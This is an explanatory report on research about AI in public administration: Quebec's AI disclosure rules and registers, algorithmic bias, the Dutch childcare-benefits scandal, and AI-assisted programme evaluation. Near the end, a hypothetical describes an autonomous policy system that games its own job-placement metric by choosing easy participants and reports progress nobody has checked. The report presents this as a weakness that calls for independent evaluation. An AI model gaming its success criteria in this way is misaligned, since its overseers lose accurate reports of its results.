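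The technology has changed too. Alpha's system used rules for extracting information and an ontology, a structured map of the concepts in its field. All three tools predate the generative AI assistants that spread from late 2022, which compose their own answers and can make convincing errors. Quebec tested a generative chatbot for its main government website in 2024 but dropped the launch because the error rate was too high, according to a senior official in L'Écho de Laval's *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire* (August 2026). The government decided to use such tools internally first, for example to help call-centre employees find answers. The study's findings on staffing and disclosure probably still apply to generative tools, but Alpha's 0.4% figure does not.

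### Quebec's later rules on disclosure and registers

Since the study, Quebec has begun to track AI across its administration. *Arrêté numéro 2024-01 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2024), a ministerial order of 28 February 2024, requires public bodies to declare every AI system or project to the government's chief information officer by 15 June each year. They must describe its purpose, the people it serves, the data involved and any estimated costs and benefits. The order also covers systems already in use, so it would apply to one like Alpha's if the law covers that organization.

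The Quebec government presented this duty as a response to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which earlier that month had recommended a public register of the government's AI systems (Gouvernement du Québec, 2024). The announcement did not mention Jacob and Souissi's study.

Declarations to the chief information officer do not by themselves inform the public, but in November 2024 the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique released a list based on them, the *Public portrait of the uses of AI in the Quebec public administration*. According to *AI in Quebec's Public Administration*, an independent analysis of the data, the list gives the name, category, responsible body, ministerial portfolio, benefits and status of each project in development or in use. An applicant could learn from it that a system like Alpha's exists, but not how often the system makes mistakes or what happens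 to the files it refuses. L'Écho de Laval reported that 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 projects by June 2026.

In *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (2025), the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique also set out a plan to make public bodies tell people directly which services use AI. It promised to propose a directive on automated decisions, but it is unconfirmed whether that directive has taken effect.

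The current principles date from 3 December 2025, when *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2025) replaced a version from June 2024. Public bodies are to tell citizens clearly when they use AI and explain the decisions that concern them. They remain fully responsible for what a system does, even when it works autonomously, and people must stay actively involved in supervision and decisions. Each body can choose measures proportionate to the risk. Alpha's early silence would clearly conflict with these principles. Its practice of not mentioning the machine's errors would also be hard to defend, because an applicant can't get a clear explanation of a decision if the employee leaves out the system that made it.

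Generative AI has its own rules. In April 2025 the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique ordered public bodies to stop testing, buying and deploying generative AI assistants, as its *Foire aux questions* (2025) explained. It lifted the suspension that December with its *Mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025), a binding instruction that public bodies could phase in over six months. Public bodies must assess the risks, train employees before deployment, test how a system handles requests likely to produce wrong answers, and provide human supervision suited to the possible effects of the system's decisions.

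In November 2026, Boudreau (2026) reported in *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* that the Parti Québécois government was dismantling the ministry behind these rules as part of a wider reorganization. It is unconfirmed which body will take over the declarations and the public list.

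## Document studies and arguments about AI in government

Jacob's interviews in Quebec covered only three organizations. For a wider view, he and his colleagues analysed government strategies, published research and public descriptions of AI systems. Later he wrote about what can go wrong when public bodies or evaluators rely on AI.

### Nearly 500 measures in 28 strategies

Jacob and Lawarée analysed 28 government AI strategies from Canada, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They identified nearly 500 public measures, or about 18 per strategy. According to Obvia, the largest categories were measures to develop organizational capabilities and those that use economic means to develop AI. For instance, a government might train specialists to build capabilities and offer grants to companies as an economic measure. Obvia attributed the large share of economic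 measures to the strategies' focus on industry and the need for talent. Some strategies addressed ethics, but many gave it little prominence.

The counts cover what governments announced, so they are a poor guide to what the policies achieved. They give a one-day workshop the same weight as a billion-dollar fund and include measures that governments never carried out. A low count for ethics does not prove that a government neglected the subject, since it can act outside its strategy. The European Union, for example, put its main rules on AI in a law, the AI Act.

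Learning what effects the strategies had requires evaluating them afterwards. France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, published such an evaluation, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, in November 2025. In the subtitle, the court calls for consolidating the policy's successes and widening its scope.

The economic emphasis has continued in Canada. The three pillars of its June 2026 national strategy are economic prosperity, Canadian autonomy in AI and responsible adoption (Obvia, 2026).

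### Reports for public servants

*Promesses et défis de la transformation numérique du secteur public* (Jacob, Defacqz and Agossou, 2022) summarizes recent research for managers who have to decide where to begin with digital transformation and get little help from national strategies. Jacob and his colleagues chose the themes after talking with public servants who had to carry out digital projects.

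They distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Digitization converts paper or other analog information into digital form, digitalization uses technology to create new ways of working, and digital transformation also changes an organization's culture and its relations with the public. For example, scanning a benefit form is digitization. Letting several offices work on the same electronic file is digitalization. Redesigning the benefit so that eligible people no longer have to apply is digital transformation.

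The promised gains from AI include lower costs, closer collaboration and more value for the public, but organizations must revise their structures, teach employees new skills and manage far more data. Jacob and colleagues also describe disintermediation, the removal of people who stand between a service and its users. This can save time, but some users depend on an intermediary, such as a social worker.

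Cairn.info lists two versions of Jacob and Souissi's literature review on social workers, dated 2022 and 2023. Both are in the same French journal and have almost identical titles, so they are probably the same study.

Software can hurt people even if it treats every group alike, for example when they lose their caseworker. *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics* (Nantel, Poisson and colleagues, 2026), a brief that Obvia submitted to Quebec's ombudsman, describes UNIR, a system at the ministry responsible for employment and social assistance. UNIR assigns tasks to available employees across the province, so people no longer have their own caseworker. They must explain their situation again to each new employee, and some have reported delays, errors and lost documents.

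Jacob examined a wider range of systems with Sébastien Brousseau, a sociologist and research professional at Obvia. Their report, *L'IA dans le secteur public* (Jacob and Brousseau, 2024), describes 11 systems in public organizations of OECD countries. It classifies each by its degree of autonomy, on a four-level scale, and by whether it directly benefits users, employees or the organization itself. Jacob and Brousseau also held three workshops in the summer of 2023 on the ethical questions these systems raise, each with five to seven Obvia members from fields such as law, medicine, ethics and software engineering.

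The report is more useful as a catalogue of possible uses than as evidence that they work. Jacob and Brousseau relied entirely on public information, some of it from the companies selling the systems, though the researchers tried to separate fact from promotion. They also deliberately left out systems that had drawn public criticism, including the one in the Dutch benefits scandal. Readers therefore can't estimate from the 11 cases how often such projects fail.

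### More than twenty biases

Failures are at the centre of their next work. Jacob and Brousseau (2025), in *Quand l'algorithme décide* ("When the algorithm decides"), deal with algorithmic bias, a systematic distortion in a computer system's outputs that can treat some people unfairly. The 176-page book lists more than twenty biases and explains when each one arises, from the definition of the problem through data collection and validation to deployment. ULaval nouvelles' *Qui prend la décision la plus équitable* (2025), an article from the university's news service, mentions historical, labelling and transfer bias among them. These terms usually have the following meanings:

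- Historical bias occurs when a system learns from accurate records of an unfair past and repeats the unfairness.
- Labelling bias occurs when people attach wrong or slanted labels to the examples from which a system learns.
- Transfer bias occurs when an organization uses a system on people or in places unlike those for which its developers built it.

The person using the system can also introduce automation bias, which Nantel and colleagues define as excessive trust in a tool meant to assist a decision.

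School dropout prediction is one of Jacob's own examples, and Quebec's public list of AI systems includes tools for dropout prevention. Suppose a school board wants software to identify students who need help. Problems could arise at each stage:

1. **Problem definition.** The board asks for a prediction of who will leave school. It might do better to ask who would stay if they received help, since the students at highest risk may need something the board can't offer.
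2. **Data collection.** Schools once gave students from poor neighbourhoods less support, and more of them left. The records are accurate, but the system learns to treat an address as a warning sign. Clerks also recorded some students who had moved away as dropouts, so some labels are wrong.
3. **Validation.** The board tests the system on 1,000 students and finds that it is right about 85% of them. But it is wrong about 108 of the 900 students in the majority group and 42 of the 100 in a minority group. Accuracy is 88% for the majority and only 58% for the minority.
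4. **Deployment.** Counsellors begin to trust the score more than their own knowledge of a student. A rural board then buys the system, although the developers trained it on city schools.

Even the overall figure of 85% means little by itself. If 100 of the 1,000 students will drop out, a program that predicts that nobody will is 90% accurate but useless, because it identifies none of the 100.

Jacob told ULaval nouvelles that people too often focus on one stage and assume that removing the biases there is enough. The example supports him, because more accurate labels would not correct a badly chosen question, and a careful test in the city would not show how the system performs in the countryside.

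### Remedies and human review

One chapter of the book offers solutions to specific problems. More generally, Jacob has stressed in public that organizations should think hard about the problem before they build anything and keep working on a system after they introduce it. In a later article on evaluation, he recommends human validation, clear statements of a tool's limits, and separate results for different groups, which the school board would need to discover the 58% figure.

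Nantel and colleagues also recommend training for public servants and accessible ways for people to contest and correct errors. They doubt that better data can solve everything. For instance, cleaner categories won't remove the assumption that people on social assistance are probably cheating and need watching.

Human review can also fail. Canada's immigration department used a tool, Chinook, that could sort applications by risk. Officers saw the risk level without knowing the reasons for it, and Nantel and colleagues report that the tool may have increased refusals, particularly of study permits. Alpha's clerks re-examined refused files without seeing the system's reasons, but they knew the system had refused those files. Mixing them with other files would be a stronger safeguard, because clerks couldn't tell which ones the system had refused.

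In the preface to *Quand l'algorithme décide*, Quebec's ombudsman recognizes the usefulness of the book's analytical grid and solutions. This suggests that the book meets a practical need, though a preface is not an independent review. No review in a scholarly journal has been confirmed.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

In the same interview, Jacob said that the Dutch government had to resign in 2021 because its tax administration had used an algorithm that rated immigrants as a higher fraud risk. The algorithm was an important part of the scandal, but Jacob's short account leaves out how the law and officials contributed.

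The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, used a risk model to select benefit applications for officials to check by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The law determined much of what happened to parents after a check. Until late 2019, the tax authority and the highest administrative court interpreted it to mean that parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials made matters worse by stopping payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency, and by denying many parents a payment plan after wrongly treating them as deliberate fraudsters.

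A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticized ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

If the tax authority had picked files at random, the model would not have led to extra checks on immigrants. But a parent with a missing receipt could still have owed the full amount. The model therefore helps explain who suffered, but the consequences were so severe mostly because of the law and the officials.

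The Dutch case only partly supports Jacob's view that ignorance of the technology is the greatest risk of AI. Ignorance does harm. Some ombudsmen told him they felt ill-equipped to help citizens wronged by an AI decision, and a minister who doesn't understand a risk model can't ask whether it uses nationality. But the Dutch repayment rule required no software, and better technical training would not have softened it. The case better supports Jacob's other claim, that responsible use takes continuing work, provided that this work includes the law and the treatment of people the system selects.

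### Can a machine decide more fairly?

Brousseau sees a paradox in governments' use of AI. Public bodies expect decisions to be more impartial if fewer people take part in them, yet the systems are opaque and reproduce society's biases. He calls the machine a mirror of society and concludes that studying algorithmic bias means, above all, studying human bias.

The comparison works well for historical bias but less well for some other kinds. If a school board moves a system from the city to the countryside, the resulting errors may not reflect anyone's prejudice. Software can also spread a bias much further than one prejudiced clerk could.

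The hope for fairer decisions still has some basis. An auditor can run the same application through a system twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and compare the results. The same test is much harder with a clerk, who may remember the first file or behave differently under observation. If the auditor finds a bias, developers can correct it everywhere at once. Brousseau himself thinks organizations can make these systems more neutral.

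A government that wants to know whether an AI system is fairer than its employees should compare their errors on the same files for each group of applicants. An imperfect system may still be an improvement if the employees do worse. But it also matters whether applicants can get an explanation and have mistakes corrected, and a system that makes fewer errors could still make both harder.

### AI as the evaluator's assistant

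Jacob has also examined evaluators' own use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the future of evaluation*, published in *Digital Government: Research and Practice*, Jacob (2025) distinguished augmented evaluation, in which AI assists people, from automated evaluation. He observed that evaluators were adopting AI more slowly than other professionals, though some applications already improved their work.

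Evaluators can use AI to transcribe interviews, summarize documents, sort long written reports into comparable categories and predict outcomes from past data. Jacob's *Beyond the Hype* (2026) concentrated on the risks of these uses and described four pitfalls. He thought most writing on the subject treated the risks too briefly.

The illusion of infallibility leads evaluators to trust results that are only probably right. A text generator may invent a reference or credit a program with an effect that nobody has demonstrated, in prose as fluent as the rest of the report. Better models make fewer of these errors, but reviewers may then check less carefully. An undetected error would violate the standard of accuracy that Jacob and Varone had applied to Belgian evaluations.

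The second pitfall is the lack of explanation. A model may give a student a risk score without showing whether attendance, grades or family background produced it. Two evaluators who ask a chatbot to summarize the same report may also receive different key messages, though two people would write different summaries too. In Jacob's work on participation, trained assistants often disagreed about the same article. But a colleague can usually defend a choice by pointing to passages in the report, while a chatbot's explanation may not describe how it produced the text.

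Jacob is also concerned about "shadow AI", the undisclosed use of AI at work. Evaluators may hide their use out of embarrassment rather than bad intent, but clients then can't tell whose judgment a report contains, and confidential data may leak. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Affect the Evaluation System?* (Palfinger, Gaisbauer and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the practice spreads. Generative AI can improve one person's work without technical training or much support from an employer, so an evaluator can start using it alone. Jacob's chapter on undeclared use is due out in 2027.

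The other two pitfalls concern what AI leaves out and whom it harms. An algorithm that rates an employment program only by how many participants have work after six months will miss changes in their well-being or independence. A chatbot's summary of a program for Indigenous communities may sound neutral but omit the history needed to understand the program. To show how data can exclude people, Jacob cites a study in which AI estimated park visits from social media images and undercounted children and non-white visitors.

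He places part of the responsibility on clients and employers, because they set the budgets and standards under which evaluators work. He adds that professional associations have ethical guidelines but have not yet given specific guidance on AI.

Some practitioners were already more optimistic by the spring of 2026. *AI Is Revolutionizing Everything. Where Can (Human) Evaluators Add the Most Value?* (2026), a commentary from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, argues that AI is ready to do much of the document review and data collection that now take up most of an evaluation's budget. It estimates that routine compliance evaluations could cost about a third of what they do today. That estimate is for a proposed way of working, not a result from completed evaluations.

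GPPi agrees with Jacob about analysis. AI tends to copy the promotional tone of policy documents, take stated intentions at face value and miss political conflicts, so people should do more of the analysis than before. GPPi also proposes spending the savings on follow-up three and six months after a report, which might help with the weak political use of reports that Jacob and Varone found in Belgium. It warns that if organizations keep the money instead, they will get cheaper evaluations that people use even less.

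### Policies that evaluate themselves

In his 2025 article, Jacob also considers the more radical possibility that AI systems could design, carry out and evaluate public policies with little or no human supervision.

In a job-training scheme, for example, the system might choose which courses to fund, select the participants, track who found work and change the courses accordingly. It could do this every week, while a conventional evaluation might arrive after the scheme had ended. Speed is the best argument for the idea, because late evaluations are often useless.

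The weakness is that the same system would choose the goal and judge its own success. If it counted only jobs held after six months, it could improve its score by selecting people who would have found work anyway. Its reports would show steady progress, but no one outside the system would have checked whether the courses helped. A separate evaluator could compare participants with similar people who had not taken part, or question the goal.

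Governments are still far from handing the whole process over to AI. According to the University of Ottawa, about 70% of countries report using AI to improve internal processes, and a third use it to help design and implement policy. Some are exploring AI as a substitute for core government functions.

However, the technical side of Jacob's scenario has become more realistic. Obvia's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes rapid advances in AI agents, which can carry out tasks with limited supervision, and in systems that combine several agents. It warns that their autonomy calls into question some existing ways of governing generative AI. In July, the Gouvernement du Québec (2026) wrote that public bodies must define the conditions under which agents can act reliably, proportionately and verifiably. For a system that runs a policy,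 a sensible condition would be that someone else chooses the criteria for success and can access the data needed to check its results.
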